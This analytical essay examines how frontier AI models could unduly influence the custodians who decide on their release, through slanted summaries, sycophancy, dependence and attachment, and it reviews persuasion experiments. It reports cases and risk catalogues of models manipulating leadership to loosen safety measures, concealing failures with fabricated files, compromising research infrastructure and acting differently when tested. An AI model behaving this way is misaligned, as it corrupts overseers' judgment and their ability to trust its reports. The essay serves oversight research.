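# Checking the judgment of people who decide about AI systems that may influence them

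## What it means for a decision-maker's judgment to be compromised

A decision-maker's judgment is compromised when something other than the merits of the case has shifted it, whether or not the person knows it. The companies that build the most advanced AI models decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to offer to the public. A few people make each decision, relying on safety tests and written reports, and AI models now help run the tests and review the reports. A model can therefore influence the people deciding about it without a bribe or threat, and perhaps without their noticing.

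Suppose an AI company has finished training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Its safety chief must decide by Friday whether to release the model to customers or keep it inside the company. The safety report is 300 pages long, so the chief asks the new model for a four-page summary, reads it carefully, looks up two passages in the full report and approves the release. Every sentence in the summary is true, but a worrying test result appears on its last page, described as "within the expected range". The result was only just within that range, and the company's testers had put it on the first page of their report.

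The safety chief is a custodian, meaning a person or body with authority over a decision that is hard or impossible to reverse. Nobody bribed the chief, who would defend the release under oath.

Parts of the case have real counterparts. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that two people at the company decided which safety standard the model required, based on a report from the company's evaluation teams. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran on the model.) Staff also work with new models before the public can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model helped the company's engineers through difficult software migrations during prerelease testing. By the time custodians rule on a model, they or their staff may already depend on it.

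### Four conditions and their remedies

A decision-maker's judgment can be compromised by bribery, coercion, capture or unnoticed influence. Calling all of these corruption is misleading, because a remedy for one often does nothing about another.

A bribed custodian knows they were paid for the decision. Investigators can trace the money, and penalties can make a bribe not worth taking. A coerced custodian also knows what is happening but usually wants a way out, so punishment is the wrong response. Protection and a private way to raise the alarm help.

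Capture happens over months or years, as a decision-maker comes to see things as the party they oversee does, through shared work, shared friends and perhaps the prospect of a job. Many captured officials are sincere. The remedies change their circumstances: whom they meet, who else gets a hearing and how long they stay in the post.

Unnoticed influence may take only an afternoon. The safety chief in the invented case has no suspicious payments, no blackmailer and no long record of siding with anyone, which makes unnoticed influence the hardest of the four conditions to deal with. Interviews, oaths and lie detectors are meant to detect differences between what people believe and what they say, but the chief believes what they say. Asking the chief to reflect harder may not help much, because they would reflect with the same judgment that the summary shifted and would find good reasons for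 the release, most of them from the summary. A captured decision-maker can be just as sincere, and the boundary between capture and unnoticed influence is blurry. But capture tends to leave a pattern across many decisions, and a custodian may rule on a particular frontier model only once.

A model can influence someone unnoticed without scheming, though some definitions come close to assuming that it schemes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviors to test for, includes "leadership manipulation", in which a model picks out key decision-makers and tailors its communications to win looser safety measures or faster deployment. In its example, a model subtly discredits safety objections with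 executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers. The catalogue describes a risk and does not claim that a custodian has already fallen for it. The safety chief's summary could have been slanted for more ordinary reasons, such as a trained habit of pleasing the reader or a tendency to smooth over caveats. The cause matters a great deal to whoever must repair the model, but less to the decision, which is equally wrong either way.

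### A compromised judge, or a sound judge with bad evidence

The safety chief's mistake has two possible explanations. Perhaps the chief's judgment was fine and the summary was a poor basis for it. Or perhaps the summary changed how the chief weighs such results. One way to tell them apart, at least in principle, is to replace the evidence. Hand the chief the full report with the worrying result on page one. If the chief now halts the release, the judge was sound and better evidence was the cure. If the chief reads the result, thinks "within the expected range" and approves the release again, better evidence has come too late, and someone else should look at the case. (Someone else might approve the release too, of course. A shifted judgment can still land on the right answer.)

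People with sound judgment often receive bad evidence even when nothing has influenced them. Technically rigorous evaluations can mislead if developers report them selectively, as *Audit Cards* (2025) argues, and developers have an interest in favorable results. The tests themselves can also be flawed. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. It did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals of that kind. That conclusion rests partly on those same tests, although Anthropic also cites its general view of how models trained in this way turn out.

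Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes evidence less reliable in another way. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, even a custodian with perfect judgment would not know how much to discount a good result.

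The two problems can also make each other worse. A custodian who has read fifty accurate summaries may not check the next one, and then the weakness lies in the custodian's habits as well as in the document.

### Influence and undue influence

Good advice changes minds too. If every change of mind after contact with a model counted as compromise, the only trustworthy custodian would be one who never listened to anything. What matters is undue influence, which replaces a person's own judgment instead of informing it. (The phrase is also the name of a legal doctrine about wills and contracts, with its own tests.)

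Philosophers have not settled a closely related distinction, between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power that differs from persuasion, coercion and physical force, and says the line is both important and hard to draw. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and says philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It also says researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

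*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that identifying manipulation by whether the influence was hidden catches both too much and too little. The order of items on a page sways readers who never notice it, but most people would not call a table of contents manipulative. Someone can also play on another person's guilt openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes guilt among its tactics, though it allows that using guilt may not be manipulative if the act the person is made to feel guilty about is seriously immoral.

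Omission is the harder case for summaries. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who sincerely and reasonably believes a conclusion, knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it, and leaves the fact out for fear that it would mislead. Suppose a human deputy had written the safety chief's summary this way. The deputy thinks the model is safe, regards the worrying result as noise, expects the chief to overreact, and leaves the result out. The deputy has not lied and may even be right that the result is noise. However, the deputy has made a judgment about that result that the chief had the authority to make. But omission alone cannot be the mark of undue influence, because every summary leaves things out, and a chief who asks for four pages out of 300 has asked for omissions. A more promising test is whether the custodian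 would stand by the change of mind after seeing what the summary left out and why.

Influence can also be undue when nothing is hidden. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, describes users who ask "what should I do", receive a complete script or plan, and carry it out with little deliberation. A custodian who asked a model whether to release that model and signed whatever came back would likewise have stopped judging, even though nobody had deceived them.

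*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and behavior change. This distinction between the process of influence and its result is useful because a large change of mind may come from an excellent argument, and a manipulative message may not change the decision at all.

### The two errors and what irreversibility does to them

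A custodian can release a model that the company should have held back, or halt one that should have gone ahead. Let *p* be the custodian's estimate of the chance that the model would do serious harm if released, *R* the loss from a wrongful release and *H* the loss from a wrongful halt. Releasing has an expected loss of *p* × *R*, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Releasing therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* is below *H* / (*R* + *H*).

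When one error is far worse than the other, a very small influence on a decision-maker's estimate can change the decision. If a wrongful release and a wrongful halt are equally bad, the threshold for halting is 50%. If a wrongful release is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2%. Suppose a slanted summary lowers the safety chief's estimate from 3% to 1%. This changes the decision from halt to release under the 2% threshold, but has no effect under the 50% threshold. Colleagues are unlikely to notice a shift of two percentage points in someone's private estimate.

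Irreversibility raises *R*, because nobody can correct the mistake later, and it gives waiting a value of its own. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the service off but cannot undo what users have already done. A month's halt usually leaves both choices open. Suppose a month of further testing would catch a dangerous model half the time, *p* is 1%, and a wrongful release causes a loss of 1,000 units. The month then prevents a loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units on average, so, leaving false alarms aside, it is worth taking if the loss from delay is smaller than that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats reversible and irreversible threats under separate claims.

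A custodian in doubt should not always halt, because delay can do serious or irreversible harm. For example, a patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's models have helped defenders secure critical software and are speeding up the development of new therapies. Anthropic sells these models and has a strong incentive to stress their benefits, although the same announcement acknowledges that Fable 5 without safeguards could enable serious damage. If a careful company halts, it may also leave the market to less careful competitors.

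The argument from competition weakens if everyone slows down together. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged the industry to slow down, amid fears that safety measures were lagging behind. But a joint slowdown would do nothing for the patient. How the harms compare depends on the model, and a custodian has to estimate them as well as *p*, so undue influence can distort either estimate.

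Many choices fall between releasing a system and halting it. With Fable 5, Anthropic sent queries on some sensitive topics to an older model, accepting that this would also affect some harmless questions. It also gave a version with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Partial releases can reduce the harm from wrongly releasing or wrongly halting a system, but they also increase the number of decisions that someone has to make well.

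Undue influence can make a decision-maker too strict with an AI system as well as too lenient. A summary that exaggerates every anomaly compromises judgment as surely as one that hides them, and a check only for excessive leniency would miss the exaggeration.

### Who assesses the assessor

If a custodian's judgment may have shifted, someone else must assess it. But the assessor may have read the same summary or worked with the same model for months, and so needs an assessor too. This is the regress problem, and AI developers already face a version of it.

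Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a draft safety assessment of its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, was fair. Its review, which appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, described the draft as accurate but expressed reservations about what the company had chosen to include. The review had some value because it made specific omissions public and Anthropic responded to them in print. However, the reviewer came from the same developer and model family as the model being assessed. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. That finding does not concern Mythos 5, but a similar bias in a reviewer would make its review less valuable.

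Outside critics have raised this point about earlier models. A commentator complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the Opus 4.6 system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues more narrowly that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human reviewers from outside the company avoid only some of these problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew partly on nonpublic evidence that Anthropic had supplied.

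A fallible assessor can usefully check a custodian, so long as the assessor's mistakes have a different origin from the custodian's. The regress is therefore not fatal, because checking a custodian does not require a final judge whom nothing could influence. Suppose two reviewers each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, they will both miss it one time in a hundred. If a single slanted source misleads both of them in the same way, they will both miss it one time in ten, and the second review will increase confidence without making detection more likely. This second case is called common-cause influence, in which one source sways several reviewers at once, so their agreement proves little.

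Three older fields each address part of this problem. Insider-threat programs guard against people who do harm through access their organization gave them. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes people who do so "wittingly or unwittingly". Conflict-of-interest rules remove people from decisions in which they have a private stake, whether or not anyone doubts their honesty. The study of regulatory capture examines how regulators come to serve the industries they oversee, or to share those industries' views.

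## How an AI system can influence the people who decide about it

An AI system can influence a custodian through five channels: money and careers tied to it, dependence on it for daily work, its advice and summaries, its flattery, and people's attachment to it. Only deliberate persuasion, one form its advice can take, requires the system to have an aim of its own. A shareholder, for example, wants the share price to rise whether or not the model has goals. So even if a developer proved that its model had no hidden goals, the model could still have shifted the custodians' judgment.

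### Money and careers

The people who decide on a release usually work for the company that built the model, and their pay, shares and prospects may depend on its success. Even if this doesn't lead anyone to lie, it can change how hard they look for problems. Suppose a noisy safety test lets a dangerous model pass 30% of the time. The safety chief accepts any pass but asks the testers to repeat a failed test, up to three attempts in all, in case the setup was faulty. Each request sounds reasonable and the file contains no false statement, but if the attempts are independent, the dangerous model now passes 66% of the time.

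Contracts, share registers and job offers document financial ties well, but they don't prove that a tie affected someone's judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who oversees an AI system should benefit from approving its output. Nearly everyone at an AI company has a financial tie to it, so applying this rule strictly to a release decision would exclude almost all of them. Bringing in outsiders only partly solves this problem. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates.

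Money does not determine people's views, though. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. This is weak evidence of how the same person would rule on a release, because asking a whole industry to slow down probably costs less than halting one's own product.

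### Dependence on the system for daily work

Staff at AI companies now hand much of their work to the models they build. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. Writing code is only part of building a model, so Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which was 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

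On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published its own figures on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI counted a task as a success only when nobody had to step in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the figures. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), gives spending in the summer.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 | Source |
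|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | The Rundown AI |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | The Rundown AI |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The Rundown AI |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) | OpenAI; The Rundown AI |

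The heaviest users at OpenAI ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bills that large show heavy use, but they don't show that the work was useful. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents during the year, so part of the rise in success may come from better delegation rather than better agents.

Still, the staff value the agents. When OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question, the median answer was that three months with frontier agents would be worth giving up 40% of the team's staff. Dependence on the agents also weakens the alternatives to them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team replaced its sessions with other work. If the company later had to switch the agents off, fewer colleagues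 would be in the habit of helping researchers.

In the earlier calculation, dependence on the model raises *H*, the loss from a wrongful halt. If *H* triples, the threshold for halting rises from 2% to about 6%. A custodian who sees a 3% chance that the model is dangerous would then release it instead of halting it, without thinking it any safer. The custodian may fairly count the extra loss because it is real, but it falls mostly on the company, while a dangerous release could harm many people outside it. A custodian who finds the model indispensable may also start to think it safer, though its usefulness is not evidence of safety.

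The pressure depends on the decision. Staff lose little by keeping a model from customers if they can still use it themselves, but they could lose a great deal by stopping its training or internal use. Even so, in July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence of critical hacking capabilities. The computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased work on other models made up about 85% of the drop. A halt is presumably easier to order when staff have another model to turn to, but it may then barely slow the research.

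Usage logs and bills can show in detail how much a custodian's department relies on a model, but not whether that reliance affected a ruling.

### Advice, summaries and the choice of what to show

No custodian can read everything, so someone or something has to choose what they see. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checking, and that about 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. Even if the reviewers judge all of these correctly, they can still miss a problem in a transcript that was ranked too low to reach them.

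People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. It often accompanies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which a later section on experiments covers. Asking the system to explain itself may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong and can act as anchors themselves. In research they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

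A model trained into a habit of dropping caveats can unintentionally slant its summaries of any subject, including itself. Agents have also concealed failures, for example by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. They could do this out of a habit of appearing to finish the job, without any plan to influence the people who decide about them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of eight researchers, who disagreed about how effective deliberate persuasion of overseers would be and where it posed the greatest risk.

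Advice leaves the best record of the five channels, provided the company keeps the custodian's request, the summary and the full report. An investigator can then compare them to see what the summary moved or left out, but cannot tell from them what the custodian would have thought without the summary. To fill that gap, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation.

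### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, mostly reinforces what the custodian already thinks. A safety chief who leans toward a release or a halt receives good reasons for whichever they favor. On a single question, then, flattery need not favor the system, but it makes the custodian more certain and removes a chance to correct a mistake.

Flattery does help the system more generally, because people come to trust a system that flatters them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges did in the same situations, and users preferred those models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality. The users rated those conversations favorably.

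Ordinary training can produce this behavior. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and if people rate agreement highly, training rewards agreement. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was excessively flattering, as discussed in a later section.) The same process could make overseers' mistakes worse over time. A tired overseer might approve a doubtful plan that an alert one would question, because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success in later training, the next model will tend to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which are harder to oversee.

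Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. It would occur only if human approvals were used in training, and they note that developers are moving toward AI-generated feedback. That shift could weaken the loop, but it would also give people fewer chances to correct the model.

The custodian's account is poor evidence of whether the model flattered them, because being agreed with feels much like being right. Conversation logs are better evidence. An investigator can also ask the model the same question twice, once as someone who favors release and once as someone who opposes it. If the model agrees both times, its agreement with the custodian is weak evidence that the custodian was right.

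### Attachment and concern for the system's welfare

An AI system can influence the people who decide about it without asking them for anything. People can grow fond of a system they talk to every day, as some users showed when they protested OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. A custodian may also come to believe that the system can suffer and that shutting it down would wrong it.

A custodian's fondness for an AI system should not affect the ruling, because it reflects the custodian rather than the case. Concern for the system's welfare is harder to classify because it may be warranted. If the system can suffer, a custodian who ignored its suffering would be judging badly. But the system's welfare affects how much would be lost by halting it, not the chance that it would harm people. A custodian who thinks a shutdown would be cruel, and then finds the test results less worrying, has let a moral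 concern alter a factual estimate. A custodian afraid of looking sentimental might make the opposite mistake and dismiss good evidence of suffering.

Of the ways a model can influence its custodian, attachment leaves the least evidence, because it involves no payment and there may be no documents to compare. A colleague might notice that the custodian has begun to speak of the model differently, but that could also mean only that the custodian has learned more about it. No one knows how often attachment affects decisions about frontier models.

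### How the system comes to produce evidence about itself

Once agents write code, run experiments and write up results, they also produce much of what a custodian will read about the next model. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by phase of AI research, including running evaluations, analyzing experiments and communicating findings. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, though high-level planning remained a very small share. By the autumn, Udinmwen reports, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Early signs of trouble can appear during training, and if an agent misses them, the custodian's report may omit them without the custodian knowing.

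AI systems even helped produce the figures on AI's role. To reach its 26% estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken them over. OpenAI likewise used an AI agent to classify whether its agents had succeeded in the months up to July. These ratings may well be accurate, but if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, a second Claude may share that tendency, and a custodian could not detect it by reading the result.

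*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model. According to the paper, the company acknowledged this circularity but did not resolve it. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. But people with full formal authority can still depend on the systems for most of what they know.

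Outside assessors reduce this problem but don't remove it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. These evaluators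 would be independent of Anthropic's management, but the records they examined would still include a great deal of Claude's work.

### Whether long use wears down the skill to oversee

Evidence from an AI system is less dangerous if the person reading it can spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use weakens this ability, or in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in.

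People who rely on AI agents may judge less well for several reasons. Attention flags during a long session, though a break may restore it. Skill fades over a longer period without practice, and rest does not restore it. A newcomer who has always worked with agents may never have acquired the skill. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and writes none, would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. Similarly, a safety chief who reads only summaries could lose the sense of which results a worried tester would put first.

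The evidence for all this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. Some of those findings involve work similar to that of a custodian's staff. For example, developers who supervised coding agents became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. Other findings are less directly relevant, such as one study's finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, which the paper calls initial evidence. Writing an essay differs from overseeing a system, and connectivity might have been lower partly because the task had become easier.

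There is also evidence that AI help can improve judgment. According to the World Economic Forum, human experts answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94% correctly. An expert who copied the model's answers would make about 6 mistakes in 100 instead of about 35. Models have also helped with checking inside AI companies. For example, Claude Mythos 5 identified omissions in the draft safety assessment of its successor.

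AI help can improve a person's average judgment and still weaken their ability to catch the system's errors. The expert who copies all of the model's answers does far better overall but catches none of its six mistakes. That trade-off is acceptable for thousands of small, correctable decisions, but for a rare, irreversible one, the six mistakes may matter more than the average. A custodian deciding on a release also has no answer key, unlike someone grading a science test, and the model's blind spots may be exactly what the custodian needs to find.

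So far, AI researchers still seem to be using their own judgment. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents improve, people will have fewer reasons to intervene, and they will lose the practice they get from intervening.

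Mitchell and colleagues dispute some critics' expectation that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that people will adapt in time, but it rests partly on users' own reports of flagging attention, which cannot show how common the problem is or how long it lasts. A stronger test would follow overseers for many months, have some of them work regularly without AI, and compare how many planted errors each group caught.

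The amount of work to check is growing as well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check, since a reader can follow a proof line by line and a computer can check a formal version. The phrase "within the expected range" is harder to check because the reader has to know what range to expect, which takes experience with the tests.

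Companies can preserve some of that experience by having overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and by rotating them between assisted and unassisted tasks. These measures take time, and people may not choose them voluntarily. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

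## Experiments on whether people notice that an AI has moved them

Experiments suggest that if a company made the simplest check and asked its safety chief whether a model had swayed them, a denial would be weak evidence. In several kinds of task, AI systems have shifted people's opinions and judgments while many of those people called the system fair or said it had not affected them.

Researchers usually measure such shifts by dividing people into groups at random. One group uses an AI system that favors a particular answer, another does not, and the difference between their average answers shows what the system did. Nobody can run this comparison on themselves, because nobody can make the same decision for the first time twice, once with the AI and once without it. The method also has a weakness. It shows how far a group moved but not which of its members moved, so it cannot settle whether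 one particular custodian's judgment has shifted. (A later section covers methods for that.)

### How far a conversation can move people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points further, more than with any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

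GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A custodian who questions a model about its summary may therefore be more easily persuaded than one who only reads it, although asking questions also helps a careful reader find out what the summary omits.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments were on political attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders had money at stake, and some prepared for weeks.

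| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None required | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
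| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI beat all of them, leading the random workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.1 points even after their coaching. The debaters matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

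Most of the advantage seems to have come from the volume of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit, and the number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners judged accuracy poorly, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An account of a model's safety can likewise feel thorough to the custodian because it contains many claims.

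These shifts fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is mildly reassuring for a society worried about elections, but it is little help to a safety chief who must decide within days whether to release a model, because the shift could last that long.

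AI has also changed what people do, which is harder than changing their opinions on a survey. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across five conditions, when random choice would have produced 20%. Such a wide range is a reason not to quote any single figure for the persuasive power of AI.

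### Influence that people did not recognize

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, so its influence may be harder to notice than that of a debating partner that argues for one side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest received suggested text from a language model that the researchers had set to favor one side.

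People who wrote with an assistant that favored social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Their opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than their writing did. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, with only 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed saying the suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

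A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, tested 2,582 people in two experiments. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of its words shifted. The shift was also larger than among people who had only read a list of the AI's arguments, so new information alone does not explain it. The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and found that those with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions, while the control group's opinions did not change. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable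 and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Many of the people who said they had not been moved may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by a full point and the other half did not move. The experiments establish that a group's average can shift measurably without most of its members reporting it, so an organization that relied on its members' reports would miss the shift.

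In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying 19 people's writing sessions to them in interviews and analyzing the logs of 1,291 sessions. An AI assistant offered suggestions whenever a writer paused, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent much of their effort judging the assistant's ideas and developing the ones they agreed with, which left less for ideas of their own. Topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word.

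The writers still felt in full control because they could edit anything. Similarly, the safety chief in the invented case can open the 300-page report at any page. The chief did look up two passages, but the summary had made those two seem worth looking up.

### Bias that stays after the advice stops

A biased AI can also change how people judge cases before it advises them on those cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder. Participants answered first, then saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of the groups sad, and could change their own. Before using the AI, they called 49.9% of the groups sad. By the final block, they called 61.4% sad in their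 first answers.

People who saw answers from other people did not drift in this way, partly because those answers were less biased. The AI label also mattered, since participants switched to the AI's answer in 33% of disagreements, but in only 17% when the researchers had told them that the same AI was a person.

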